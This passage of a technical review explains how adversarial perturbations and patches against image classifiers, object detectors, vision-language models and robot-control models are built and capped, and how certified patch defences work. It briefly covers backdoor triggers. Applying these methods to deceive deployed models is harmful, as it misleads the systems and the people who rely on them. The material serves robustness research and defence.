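| Gap between probabilities | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| Shortfall of the target's probability from 0.5 | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
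| Gap between logits | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |

The best objective was the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, or zero once the target leads. With this objective, projection needed slightly less distortion than tanh, and clipping inside the objective needed about 20% more than projection. The order was the same for the hardest target classes, with distortions of 5.89 for projection, 6.03 for tanh and 7.50 for clipping. The expected trouble with momentum did not show up in these averages, even though Adam uses momentum.

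The objective mattered more. With projection, replacing the logits with probabilities raised the mean distortion from 3.41 to 15.06 and lowered the success rate to 74%. The means include only successful searches, so the tanh mean of 3.22 in the same row covers only 44% of the instances.

Objectives based on probabilities work badly because softmax also has flat regions. When a classifier is confident in the correct class, the target's probability is near zero and barely changes with small changes in the image. Carlini and Wagner found that the average gradient of one such objective was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, roughly 500,000 times as large. A constant large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later, when the search follows the steepest way to the target class regardless of the perturbation's size.

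### Enforcing the budget and the pixel range together

A single clip can enforce both an L-infinity budget and the valid pixel range. A pixel that starts at x is clipped to stay between a = max(x − ε, 0) and b = min(x + ε, 1). *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that this clip is the exact projection onto the overlap of the budget and the pixel range.

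Tanh can also enforce both. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, describe a software library that writes the altered pixel, in effect, as

a + (b − a) · (tanh(z) + 1)/2

Every value of z gives a valid pixel within the budget. To start from the original image, the library inverts the formula:

z = arctanh(2(x − a)/(b − a) − 1)

It multiplies the number inside the arctanh by 0.999999, because a completely black or white pixel would otherwise have an infinite starting value. Carlini and Wagner's own L-infinity attack needs more computation and, as Nicolae and colleagues note, does not guarantee that the perturbation stays within a set limit.

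The starting point affects how easily a pixel can move. With a budget of 0.1, three pixels of different brightness begin as follows.

| Original pixel | Limits | Starting z | Change in pixel per unit of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.02 | 0 to 0.12 | −0.80 | 0.033 |
| 0 | 0 to 0.1 | −7.25 | 0.0000001 |

The black pixel's derivative is a millionth of the grey pixel's, so plain gradient descent hardly changes it at first. The Toolbox uses gradient descent with a search for the best step length, but changing that length speeds up or slows down all pixels together. This is less of a problem with Adam, which divides each pixel's step by the typical size of that pixel's recent gradients. Images of handwritten digits are mostly black background, so these tiny derivatives may also explain why tanh failed so often with the probability-based objectives, though Carlini and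 Wagner did not test this.

The simpler formula x + ε·tanh(w) avoids the slow start because every pixel starts at w = 0, where tanh is steepest. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025), who study attacks that do not use gradients, note in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* that this formula covers the L-infinity budget. But it ignores the pixel range, so the search must still clip the altered image to valid values.

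Tanh never reaches the limit, whereas the best L-infinity perturbation for a linear score changes every pixel by exactly that limit. The shortfall has little practical effect because image files store pixel values as whole numbers. With a budget of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, any change above 9.5 rounds to 10, and 10 tanh(w) reaches 9.5 at w = 1.83. Rounding can break an attack that uses very small perturbations. When this happened, Carlini and Wagner adjusted one pixel at a time, which always restored the attack.

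### Projecting onto two limits at once

Enforcing the limits one after the other can waste part of an L1 budget. As the four-pixel example showed, an L1 budget favours putting the whole change on one pixel. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) capped the change to each colour value and measured how well three existing attacks still worked.

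Suppose a step produces the changes (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the L1 budget is 0.5 and the cap is 0.2. Projecting onto the L1 budget alone means subtracting the same amount from every entry, stopping at zero, until the total is 0.5. Subtracting 0.2 gives (0.4, 0.1, 0). Clipping this to the cap gives (0.2, 0.1, 0), a total of only 0.3 out of the allowed 0.5. The exact projection onto both limits is (0.2, 0.2, 0.1), which uses the full budget.

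Shirian and colleagues compute the exact projection after every step. They subtract an amount λ from the size of each entry, clip the result to the cap and the pixel range, and use bisection to find the λ that meets the budget. If clipping alone meets the budget, λ is zero.

The tests covered 18 combinations of attack, classifier and image collection. In each, at least one cap of 32/255 or lower kept at least 95% of the original attack success rate. The median reduction in the largest change to a pixel value was 80%. For example, one attack on ResNet-50 succeeded on 89.0% of ImageNet photographs without a cap and on 85.0% with a cap of 4/255. Classifiers trained on adversarial examples varied more in how well they withstood capped attacks.

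Clipping a finished perturbation worked much worse than enforcing the cap during the search, which preserved up to 88 percentage points more attack success. Clipping at the end discards any change above the cap, while a search that enforces the cap can move that change to other pixels.

On a vision transformer, one attack's success rate rose from 63.5% without a cap to 67.3% with a cap of 4/255. A tighter limit cannot make the best possible perturbation stronger, so the uncapped search must have missed better perturbations. Differences of a few points between caps can therefore reflect how well the search works under each cap.

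### Putting the cap inside a generator

A generator is a second network trained to output perturbations. Training adjusts its weights instead of adjusting a perturbation directly, and projecting those weights would not keep the output within the budget. The cap therefore has to be part of the computation that produces the perturbation, and training has to compute gradients through it.

In *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017), Hayes and Danezis built a generator that turns 100 random numbers into a universal perturbation. They multiply its output by a factor no larger than ε divided by the output's norm. The factor starts at about a tenth of this maximum and rises whenever the training loss stops falling. The loss also penalizes the norm of the scaled perturbation, but if the factor adjusts fully to each output, that norm is constant and the penalty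 doesn't affect the gradient.

Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, presented a similar method, GAP. It feeds a fixed random pattern to the generator and multiplies the output by

min(1, ε / norm of the output)

This shrinks an output that is too large and leaves a smaller one unchanged. GAP then adds the perturbation to an image and clips the sum to the valid range. The table compares GAP's fooling rates, in percent, with those of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' 2016 algorithm for universal perturbations. Both budgets are on the 0 to 255 scale.

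| Budget | Classifier | GAP | 2016 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 10 | VGG-16 | 83.7 | 78.8 |
| L-infinity, 10 | VGG-19 | 80.1 | 77.8 |
| L-infinity, 10 | Inception | 82.7 | 78.9 |
| L2, 2,000 | VGG-16 | 93.9 | 90.3 |
| L2, 2,000 | VGG-19 | 94.9 | 84.5 |
| L2, 2,000 | ResNet152 | 79.5 | 88.5 |

GAP did nine percentage points worse on ResNet-152, and Poursaeed and colleagues do not explain why. Rescaling to an L2 budget is unlikely to be the whole reason, because Hayes and Danezis also rescaled to an L2 budget of 2,000, and their perturbations gave ResNet-152 an error rate of 91.4%, compared with 90.1% for the 2016 algorithm. Like GAP, though, their generator did better under L-infinity. On images not used in training, it outperformed the 2016 algorithm in all six L-infinity comparisons but in only two of the six L2 ones.

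*NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2017) used tanh instead. The last layer of its generator applies tanh to each entry and multiplies the result by the budget of 10. To make the generator produce varied perturbations, the loss also rewards pairs that affect the classifier's output differently. Averaged over 100 perturbations for each classifier, NAG's fooling rate was higher than the 2016 algorithm's on five of six networks, including GoogLeNet (90.4% against 78.9%). It was slightly lower on VGG-16 (77.6% against 78.3%).

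These results do not show whether tanh or rescaling is the better cap. GAP did better than NAG on VGG-16 (83.7% against 77.6%) but worse on VGG-19 (80.1% against 83.8%). The two methods used different generators and loss functions, and only NAG had to produce varied perturbations. The baselines also differ slightly, since GAP's table lists the 2016 algorithm at 78.8% on VGG-16.

Both methods soon appeared in work on backdoors. LIRA, an attack that trains a generator to make triggers, uses a tanh output, and one trigger-inversion method uses a pair of tanh functions for each pixel.

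### The same output under three caps

Suppose a generator's raw output is u = (30, 10, −5) and the L-infinity budget is 10. The table shows the perturbation each cap produces.

| Cap | Perturbation | L2 length |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | (10, 10, −5) | 15.0 |
| 10·tanh(u/10) | (9.95, 7.6, −4.6) | 13.4 |
| Rescaling by the largest entry | (10, 3.3, −1.7) | 10.7 |

Clipping changes only the entries above the limit. Tanh leaves small entries almost unchanged and compresses large ones. Rescaling preserves the direction of the output, so one large entry shrinks all the others and leaves them well below the limit. If the loss rises by 1 for each unit added to either of the first two entries or subtracted from the third, the clipped perturbation raises it by 25, the tanh one by 22.2 and the rescaled one by 15. The best possible perturbation, (10, 10, −10), would raise it by 30.

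The gap closes if training makes the raw output more even. Whether it does depends on the gradient that each cap passes back to the generator. We write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the capped perturbation.

Clipping leaves the gradient unchanged for entries inside the limit and sets it to zero for entries outside. The raw value of 30 therefore gets no gradient, and it can change only if gradients from other pixels change the generator's weights. The raw value of 10 is exactly at the limit, where the derivative jumps from 1 to 0.

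With tanh, the chain rule multiplies each entry of g by 1 − tanh²(u/10). For the three raw values, the factors are about 0.01, 0.42 and 0.79. An output of 30 gets about 1% of its gradient and an output of 60 gets about 0.002%, so large outputs barely change during training. This does little harm if they have the right sign, because they are already close to the limit. If the sign is wrong, the raw value has to move back through zero, and it moves slowest at the start.

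Similar problems arise outside image classification. *NFPO* (2026), on training robots, compares hard clipping and tanh as limits on a quantity in the training objective. Under hard clipping, samples beyond the limit have zero gradient, so the optimiser can no longer move them back. Tanh instead weakens their gradient gradually. In *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026), a generator perturbs the numerical representation of a language model's prompt, with a scaled tanh as its final step. The paper uses tanh for its smooth gradients but reports that hard clipping behaves similarly, so the difference may be small in practice.

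### Why rescaling teaches only direction

When the raw output is longer than an L2 budget, rescaling gives δ = ε·u/‖u‖. Doubling u leaves δ unchanged, so the loss cannot depend on the length of u. Write r = u/‖u‖ for the direction of the output. Differentiating gives

gradient with respect to u = (ε/‖u‖) · (g − (g · r)r)

The term (g · r)r is the part of g that points along the output. Rescaling removes this part and passes on the rest.

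For example, let u = (30, 40) and ε = 10. The output has length 50, so r = (0.6, 0.8) and δ = (6, 8). If g = (1, 0), so the loss rises only with the first entry, then g · r = 0.6, and subtracting 0.6r from g leaves (0.64, −0.48). Multiplying by 10/50 gives (0.128, −0.096), which is perpendicular to u. The gradient for the second entry is negative, even though the loss does not depend on that entry directly, because lowering it leaves more of the budget for the first.

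A step perpendicular to u makes u slightly longer, by Pythagoras' theorem. If a search adjusts u directly, u therefore gets longer with each step, the factor ε/‖u‖ shrinks, and learning slows down. In a generator, the same weights affect many pixels, and an update can also shorten the output. When the output is within the budget, GAP's factor is 1 and the full gradient passes through, including the part that changes the length.

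Rescaling by the largest entry also removes any effect of length, but it treats the entries differently. In the earlier example, where u was (30, 10, −5) and g was (1, 1, −1), the gradient with respect to u is (−0.17, 0.33, −0.33). Training therefore lowers the largest entry of u and increases the magnitude of the other two. Raising the first entry of the perturbation would increase the loss, but that entry is already at the limit of 10. Lowering its raw value in u moves the other two entries of the perturbation closer to the limit.

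This fits what Poursaeed and colleagues observed. With an L-infinity cap, GAP spread the perturbation over the image, using as much of the allowed change at each pixel as possible. With an L2 cap, one of its perturbations had a bird-like shape in one corner. The generators for the two caps also had different designs, so the cap may not be the only cause of the difference.

### Tanh does not cap the total change

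Tanh treats each pixel separately, so it enforces an L-infinity budget but not an L2 budget. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each changes by 10, the L2 norm is 10 × √150,528, or about 3,880, which is nearly twice the L2 budget of 2,000 that GAP and the 2016 algorithm used.

An L2 budget has the opposite weakness, because it limits the total change but not the change to any one pixel. With a budget of 2,000, a perturbation could change all 150,528 values by about 5 each, or 61 of them by the full 255, which is enough to turn 20 black pixels white.

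Researchers comparing attacks under both norms therefore need to convert one budget into the other. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), which studies neural networks as models of the brain, does this for images of the same size. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, it uses an L2 budget of 5 and an L-infinity budget of 3/255, which allows an L2 norm of up to about 4.6.

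A perturbation with a smaller L2 norm can be more effective than one with a larger norm. On VGG-16, both GAP and the 2016 algorithm had higher fooling rates with an L2 budget of 2,000 than with an L-infinity budget of 10, even though the L-infinity budget allows almost twice the L2 norm. The L2 budget lets a search put more of the change where the classifier responds most.

The Toolbox formula for enforcing both limits depends on the original pixel, but a universal perturbation has to work on many images. Methods such as GAP cap the perturbation first and then clip each altered image to the pixel range. Raising a pixel that is already white has no effect, so the actual change is often smaller than the perturbation and differs between images. That image also gives no gradient for that pixel, but other images in the batch still can.

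### Penalties instead of hard caps

A penalty adds the size of the perturbation to the objective instead of limiting it. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

and uses tanh to keep the pixels in range. The constant c sets how much a change in the classifier's answer is worth relative to the size of the perturbation. *DASH* (2025), which combines several attacks into one, describes PGD's budget as a hard constraint and this penalty as a soft one.

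The four-pixel score shows what c does. Its weights are (3, −1, 0.5, 0.5), the score is now −0.4, and the answer changes when the score reaches zero. If f is the remaining distance to zero, the best δ for a small c is c/2 times the weights, which raises the score by 5.25c. At c = 0.05, the score rises by 0.26 and the answer stays the same. At c = 0.076, the score reaches zero with a perturbation of length 0.12. Increasing c further doesn't change δ, because f is already zero and only the penalty on size remains.

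In a real network, setting c too high can produce a needlessly large perturbation, because the search moves straight toward the target class. On handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger. They therefore look for the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases, the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the best they could find by varying c, and in 98% it was within 30%.

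Penalty methods are slow because they repeat the search for each value of c. The test of the three methods ran 10,000 steps for each of 20 values, or 200,000 steps per instance. Carlini and Wagner report that their attacks typically took 10 to 100 times as long as earlier L2 and L-infinity attacks, except for a method that takes many small gradient-sign steps, which was about 10 times as fast as theirs. But a penalty method estimates the smallest perturbation that works on each image, while a hard cap tests whether an attack succeeds at one chosen size.

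An ordinary penalty works badly with the L-infinity norm, because the norm depends only on the largest change. If two pixels change by 0.5 and 0.49, the penalty acts only on the first. The next step may lower the first and raise the second, and the search can then alternate between them without making progress. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold. Whenever all the changes fall below it, they reduce the threshold by 10% and repeat.

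A penalty can also allow a perturbation to exceed a budget slightly. Suppose a search changes one pixel by δ to raise a score of 3δ, and subtracts a penalty of (ρ/2)(δ − 0.1)² when δ exceeds a budget of 0.1. The best δ is 0.1 + 3/ρ, which is 0.2 when ρ = 30 and 0.101 when ρ = 3,000. Only an infinitely large ρ would enforce the budget exactly, and very large penalties make the objective hard to optimise.

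The augmented Lagrangian method solves this with a moderate ρ by adding a second, linear penalty, λ(δ − 0.1), and adjusting λ during the search. In the example, λ starts at 0 and ρ = 30, so the first solution is 0.2. The method then increases λ by ρ times the excess, or 30 × 0.1 = 3. The linear penalty now exactly cancels the slope of the score, so the next solution is 0.1.

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to find universal perturbations for data such as loan applications and network traffic. The researchers minimise the L2 norm under the constraints that the classifier gives the wrong answer and the altered data obeys rules such as a fixed relation between debt and income. Clipping each value separately could not enforce such a rule, because it links several values.

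Their attack success rates were 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points higher than those of the strongest competing method on each dataset. An attack counted as successful only if its result obeyed the rules, which puts methods that ignore the rules at a disadvantage. The gains therefore do not show that penalties find stronger perturbations in general.

### Caps in 2025 and 2026

Clipping for L-infinity and rescaling for L2 are still regularly used. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* applies them after each step, and DM-UAP also clips to an L-infinity budget.

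Some recent methods rescale the gradient before taking a step. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) compares three single-step attacks, which use the sign of the gradient, the gradient divided by its L2 norm, and the gradient divided by its largest entry. All three then clip the image to the valid range. For the four-pixel score with a budget of 0.1, dividing by the largest entry gives (0.1, −0.033, 0.017, 0.017). This raises the score by 0.35, compared with 0.5 for the sign step, although both perturbations have the same L-infinity norm.

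*Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) applies a similar rule to a system that detects network intrusions. For each input that still gets its original answer, it adds a gradient step whose L2 norm equals the full budget, then projects the total back within the budget. If the existing perturbation already uses the full budget and the new step is perpendicular to it, projection shrinks both by 29%. Recent inputs therefore influence the result much more than early ones.

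*GENADA* (2026), which attacks classifiers of time series such as sensor readings, runs its generator T times. Each time, it passes the output through an activation function and multiplies it by ε/T. If the activation stays between −1 and 1, the total perturbation cannot exceed an L-infinity budget of ε, so the method needs no projection. But later steps cannot fully make up for early ones in the wrong direction. With ε = 10 and T = 10, a perturbation value that rises by 1 for three steps and then falls by 1 for seven ends at −4, even if −10 would be best.

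Searches that don't use gradients also need a cap, though losing the derivative isn't a problem for them. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) evolves a population of candidate perturbations. It limits each pixel's change based on how much that pixel varies across the training images, and also favours candidates with smaller norms.

In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) combine a hard cap with penalties. They modify a trained classifier's weights to plant a backdoor, then search for a trigger that activates it. They clip the trigger to ±30/255 inside the objective, which creates the flat spots that Carlini and Wagner described. They also penalise the trigger's L2 norm and, after each step, move every entry of the unclipped pattern 0.001 closer to zero. This shrinking does not depend on the gradient, so it can bring an entry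 back from a flat spot.

Eggen and colleagues apply their cap only during the search. The algorithm returns the pattern unclipped, and they then multiply it by 0.5 for one type of classifier and by 2 for the other. With a multiplier of 2, even a pattern within the cap could change a pixel by 60/255.

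## From faint noise to visible patches, from 2017

Clipping, tanh and rescaling limit how much pixel values can change. A patch is instead limited by its area, usually given as a percentage of the image.

### The patch formula

*LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) uses the earlier mask formula, (1 − m)·x + m·p, which replaces the image x with the patch p wherever the mask m is 1.

The gradient with respect to p is the gradient with respect to the altered image, multiplied by m. The search therefore works as before but updates only the pixels under the mask. Karmon and colleagues clip p to the range 0 to 1 after each step.

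Unlike a universal perturbation, a patch looks the same on every image. But it hides the pixels beneath it, so a model may fail just because part of the object is missing. A fair test therefore needs a control, such as a grey or random patch of the same size in the same place.

A small area still allows a large change. A patch of 32 × 32 pixels covers 2% of a 224 × 224 photograph and contains 3,072 colour values. If each value changes by 128 on the 0 to 255 scale, the L2 norm of the change is about 7,100. GAP and the 2016 algorithm for universal perturbations limited the L2 norm to 2,000.

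### Averaging over images, positions and angles

In their first experiment, Karmon and colleagues computed each patch for one photograph and one position. When they shifted the patch by a single pixel, the classifier again predicted the original class with high confidence. The patch also stopped working when they moved it to another photograph, unless they copied a border of the first photograph along with it.

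Brown and colleagues avoid this by optimising the patch for many situations at once. They choose p to maximise

E[log P(target class | A(p, x, l, t))]

The function A applies a transformation t, such as rotation or scaling, to the patch p and pastes it onto image x at location l. E is the average over random images, locations and transformations. Each step of the search draws new random examples and adjusts p to raise the target's log-probability on them.

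Averaging over positions changes which pattern the search picks. Suppose a pattern of fine stripes raises the target's log-probability by 2 at one position but lowers it by 2 one pixel to the side, where the light and dark stripes have swapped places. A broad blob raises it by 1 at both positions. A search at the original position alone picks the stripes, but a search that averages over both positions picks the blob, because its average gain is 1 and the stripes' is 0.

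Printing and photographing a pattern also moves, turns and resizes it. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018), which proposes a defence against patches, notes that ordinary adversarial noise loses its effect when the camera angle, rotation or lighting changes. A pattern that depends on exact pixel alignment fails under these changes, but one optimized over many sampled variations often still works. Athalye and colleagues had introduced this method, called expectation over transformation, to make 3D-printed objects that fool a classifier from different angles. *DPatch* (2018), which extends patch attacks to object detectors, also attributes a patch's robustness to the random positions, scales and rotations used in its training.

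In Brown and colleagues' demonstration, VGG-16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed sticker beside the banana, the model classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. But the search optimises a patch only for the variations it samples. Brown and colleagues recommend keeping the sticker within 20 degrees of vertical, and they did not optimise its colours for printing. The sticker had some effect on a phone app whose classifier they had not used in the search, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

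### How much area a patch needs

Brown and colleagues tested each patch size on 400 photographs, placing the patch at random. According to Karmon and colleagues, the patch had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time when the attacker had access to the network. A disguised patch needed to cover about 35%. As a control, Brown and colleagues pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which was much less effective than the optimised patches.

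Karmon and colleagues attacked one network, Inception v3, with patches covering about 2% of the image. In some experiments they let the patch contain pixel values below 0 or above 1, which no image file can hold. The table shows how often each kind of patch succeeded.

| Patch | Target class with at least 90% confidence | Target class | Any wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image and position, unrestricted values | 79% | 91% | 98% |
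| Any image, unrestricted values | 43% | 89% | 100% |
| Any image, valid pixel values | 28.3% | 74.1% | 78.9% |

Only the last row describes patches that someone could save as part of a picture. Karmon and colleagues used 14 target classes and 100 new photographs for the patches meant to work on any image.

Success depended heavily on the target class. With valid pixel values, the "baseball" patch worked on 98% of banana photographs and the "volcano" patch on 6%. Karmon and colleagues suggest that small patches can imitate classes with a distinctive local texture more easily than classes that depend on an overall shape. The original class also mattered. On photographs of hatchets, the baseball patch worked half the time, and no other patch worked more than 7% of the time.

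The 2% and 10% figures are not directly comparable, because Karmon and colleagues did not rotate or resize their patches and required less consistent success. They also maximised the gap between the target's logit and the original class's logit, an objective similar to the one that had worked best for Carlini and Wagner.

The two groups disagree about why patches work. Brown and colleagues think that a classifier learns to identify the most prominent object in a picture, and that a patch can be more prominent than any real object. Karmon and colleagues tested this by adjusting patched images until the classifier returned the original class. Many of the changes fell outside the patch, and in some cases the patch itself hardly changed. They conclude that the network often does not treat the patch as the main cause of its output. But their test shows where small changes most easily restore the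 original class, which may not be where the error comes from.

### Choosing the position

An attacker can fix the patch's position, choose it at random or search for the position where the model is most sensitive. Position can matter even for a patch optimised over random positions. When Karmon and colleagues slid their unrestricted patches across the test photographs, the target class reached 90% confidence at 83% of positions on average. With the patch in the bottom right corner, it reached that level on only 43% of photographs. Part of the difference may come from patches that covered the main object.

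Several methods choose a patch's position as well as its appearance. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes PS-GAN, which places patches according to visual attention, an estimate of which parts of the image influence the model most. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), which provides ready-made patches for testing classifiers, lists an attack that uses reinforcement learning to choose position and texture.

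Another way to find sensitive places is to cover each part of the image in turn and measure how the output changes. Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, do this with models that answer questions about images in text. Their attack, HardPatch, needs only the model's answers:

1. Divide the image into 49 regions.
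2. Black out one region at a time and measure how much the meaning of the answer changes.
3. Replace the most sensitive region with noise and adjust the noise to bring the answer closer to a chosen text.
4. If that is not enough, continue with the next region, up to a maximum of four, or about 8% of the image.

Ai and colleagues score the similarity between the answer and the chosen text from 0 to 1. Across four models and three tasks on one image collection, the average score was 0.45 for unaltered images, 0.70 when HardPatch took the regions in random order and 0.85 when it took them in order of sensitivity. The choice of region therefore explains a good deal of the effect. Hiding part of the image explains very little of it, since blacking out regions without adding noise gave about 0.47 in a control on three models.

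These are similarity scores, not success rates. Most of the tests capped the noise at 16/255, so HardPatch is closer to faint noise in a few places than to a sticker. Ai and colleagues report 150 queries per attack. That seems too low for the settings they describe, because ranking the regions takes 49 queries and a single update of the noise tries 200 random changes.

*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) presents PatchBandit, a method for attacking object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and label them. The method uses only the detector's confidence scores. It predicts the gain from placing the patch at each position, based on features such as overlap with an object and local texture, and updates the prediction after each attempt. It improves the patch's pattern by trying small random changes,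 and enlarges the patch only when progress stalls.

An attack counts as successful if it lowers the confidence of the top class by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or less. PatchBandit succeeded on 77.5% of images against the detector YOLOv5, with a median patch area of 8.3% of the image. It succeeded on 89.7% against Faster R-CNN, with a median area of 0.9%, and on 59.1% against YOLOS, a transformer-based detector, with a median area of 8.3%. A fixed-size patch covering 14.8% of the image succeeded on 71.1% of images against YOLOv5, so choosing the size for each image raised the success rate while typically using a smaller patch.

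On YOLOv5, PatchBandit succeeded slightly more often without the position features, on 78.9% of images. This version could still try different positions, so the result does not show that position is unimportant. MohajerAnsari and colleagues compare PatchBandit with other versions of itself, not with a plain patch, so it is unclear how much of its success comes from the patch covering the object.

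The paper also gives two figures for the median number of queries on YOLOv5, 49 and 1,079. The second is about 22 times the first, and the same ratio appears for Faster R-CNN (8 and 177), so the 49 probably counts rounds of the search, each with about 22 queries.

### Patches that look natural

Brown and colleagues disguised some patches by adding the constraint ‖p − p₀‖∞ < ε, which keeps the patch p close to a chosen picture p₀. This brings back a limit on how far each pixel can move, but the limit is relative to p₀ instead of the original image. They also made a version that resembled a tie-dye peace sign.

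TnT, a method from 2021, searches the inputs of an image generator instead. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into a picture of something natural, such as a flower. With Brown and colleagues' notation, one can write the search as choosing z to maximise

E[log P(target class | A(G(z), x, l, t))]

Backpropagation passes the gradient through the classifier and the generator to z. The generator's weights stay fixed, whereas GAP trains its generator's weights to produce perturbations. Every candidate is a picture that the generator can make, so the patch looks natural without a separate penalty. This also limits the search to a smaller set of candidates, so the best patch among them may be weaker than the best patch overall.

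The same idea works without gradients, but it can take many queries. MohajerAnsari and colleagues describe Patch of Invisibility, a 2023 attack on object detectors that searches a generator's inputs this way. It used about 110,000 queries to lower a detector's average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, to 23%.

### Attacks on classifiers and robots in 2026

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested ten classifiers on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with patches from *ImageNet-Patch*. The table shows six of the classifiers.

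| Classifier | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy with patch | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 64.6% | 8.4% | 26.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 76.1% | 29.8% | 46.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.7% | 60.9% | 7.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 46.5% | 11.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.1% | 82.7% | 0.7% |
| Swin-Tiny | 85.7% | 83.7% | 0.7% |

The patches had little effect on the two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny. But the patches came from a search on three older networks, AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet, so the results for other networks measure how well the patches transfer. A search on the transformers themselves might find much stronger patches.

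Adding random noise to the patched images raised the attack success rate on ResNet-18 from 46.1% to 78.3% and lowered the model's accuracy to 3.4%. Kumar and Agarwal give no accuracy for noise alone, so the noise could explain much of the lost accuracy. The rise in attack success is better evidence that noise makes the patch more effective, because noise alone would not be expected to favour the target class.

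Patches can be very effective against models that control robots. In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) attacked π0, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. π0 starts each movement as random noise and refines it in ten steps. DRIFT optimises one patch to change the first step as much as possible. The patch measures 32 × 32 pixels, about 2% of the wrist camera's image, and stays in a fixed place over the gripper.

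In simulation, the patch caused π0 to fail 99.8% of the tasks it could otherwise complete. A random patch of the same size caused it to fail only 3.7%, so hiding part of the view was not the main cause of the failures. The robot closed its gripper within the first seven control steps, long before it reached the object. Tae and Lee computed the patch on one group of tasks, and it worked equally well on three others.

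Targeting more steps weakened the attack. A patch optimised against the first three steps together succeeded 77.5% of the time. Tae and Lee found that the gradients for early and late steps point in conflicting directions, so they partly cancel when added.

They also tested a cap on how far each pixel could move from a starting picture. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the attack broke at most 8.2% of tasks with a cap of 0.05 or less, but 97% with a cap of 0.1. A patch can therefore work without using the full range of pixel values.

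The newer π0.5 was harder to attack. An attacker needed a 64 × 64 patch, about 8% of the image, to break 99.3% of its tasks, while a random patch broke 6.5%. A patch of that size computed on π0 broke only 8.9% of π0.5's tasks, so an attacker needs access to the model in use.

Random patches sometimes do more harm. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) placed patches covering 5% of the image at random positions in a robot's camera view. Random noise cut the success rate of OpenVLA, another robot model, from 68.8% to 49.0%, and plain grey cut it to 48.2%. Without these controls, an attack on OpenVLA could get credit for a drop of about 20 percentage points that noise or grey patches would also have caused.

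### Defences that come with a proof

Many defences against patches fail once an attacker designs a patch to defeat them. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for certain images, no patch up to a stated size can succeed, even if the attacker knows how the defence works.

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, hide parts of the image and compare the classifier's answers. They use a set of masks such that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is. For example, in a row of 12 pixels, masks over pixels 1–4, 4–7, 7–10 and 9–12 are enough for any patch two pixels wide. PatchCleanser then proceeds as follows:

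1. Classify the image once with each mask. If all the answers agree, return that class.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority, keep it in place and add every mask in the set on top of it, one at a time.
3. If all the answers with two masks match the answer with that one mask, return that class. If no mask passes this test, return the majority answer.

The proof applies to an image if the classifier predicts the correct class under every pair of masks when there is no patch. If a patch is then added, one mask covers it completely, so the prediction under that mask is correct and stays correct when any second mask is added. The classifier may predict the wrong class under a mask that leaves the patch visible. But one of the masks added in step 2 then covers the patch and restores the correct prediction, so the wrong prediction fails the test.

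On ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean images correctly. For 62.1% of images, it guaranteed the correct class against any single square patch, anywhere in the image, covering up to 2% of its area. Earlier certified defences had reached only about 55% accuracy on clean images. The guarantee doesn't cover patches larger than the masks allow for. Checking it also requires the true class, so the 62.1% estimates how often the defence will hold but can't be used to confirm that the answer for a particular new image is correct.

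Other defences guarantee only that they will detect a patch. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces HiCert, which raises a warning if the classifier gives any masked version of the image a different answer from the whole image, or an answer with low confidence. HiCert can guarantee that it will detect a patch added to a clean image if every wrong answer on masked versions of the clean image has low confidence.

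Suppose a patch changes the classifier's answer for a picture of a dog to "cat". When a mask covers the patch, the classifier gives the same answer as it would for the clean image under the same mask. If that answer is not "cat", it differs from the answer for the whole image, which triggers a warning. If it is "cat", the classifier was already wrong on the masked clean image, so its confidence is low, which also triggers a warning.

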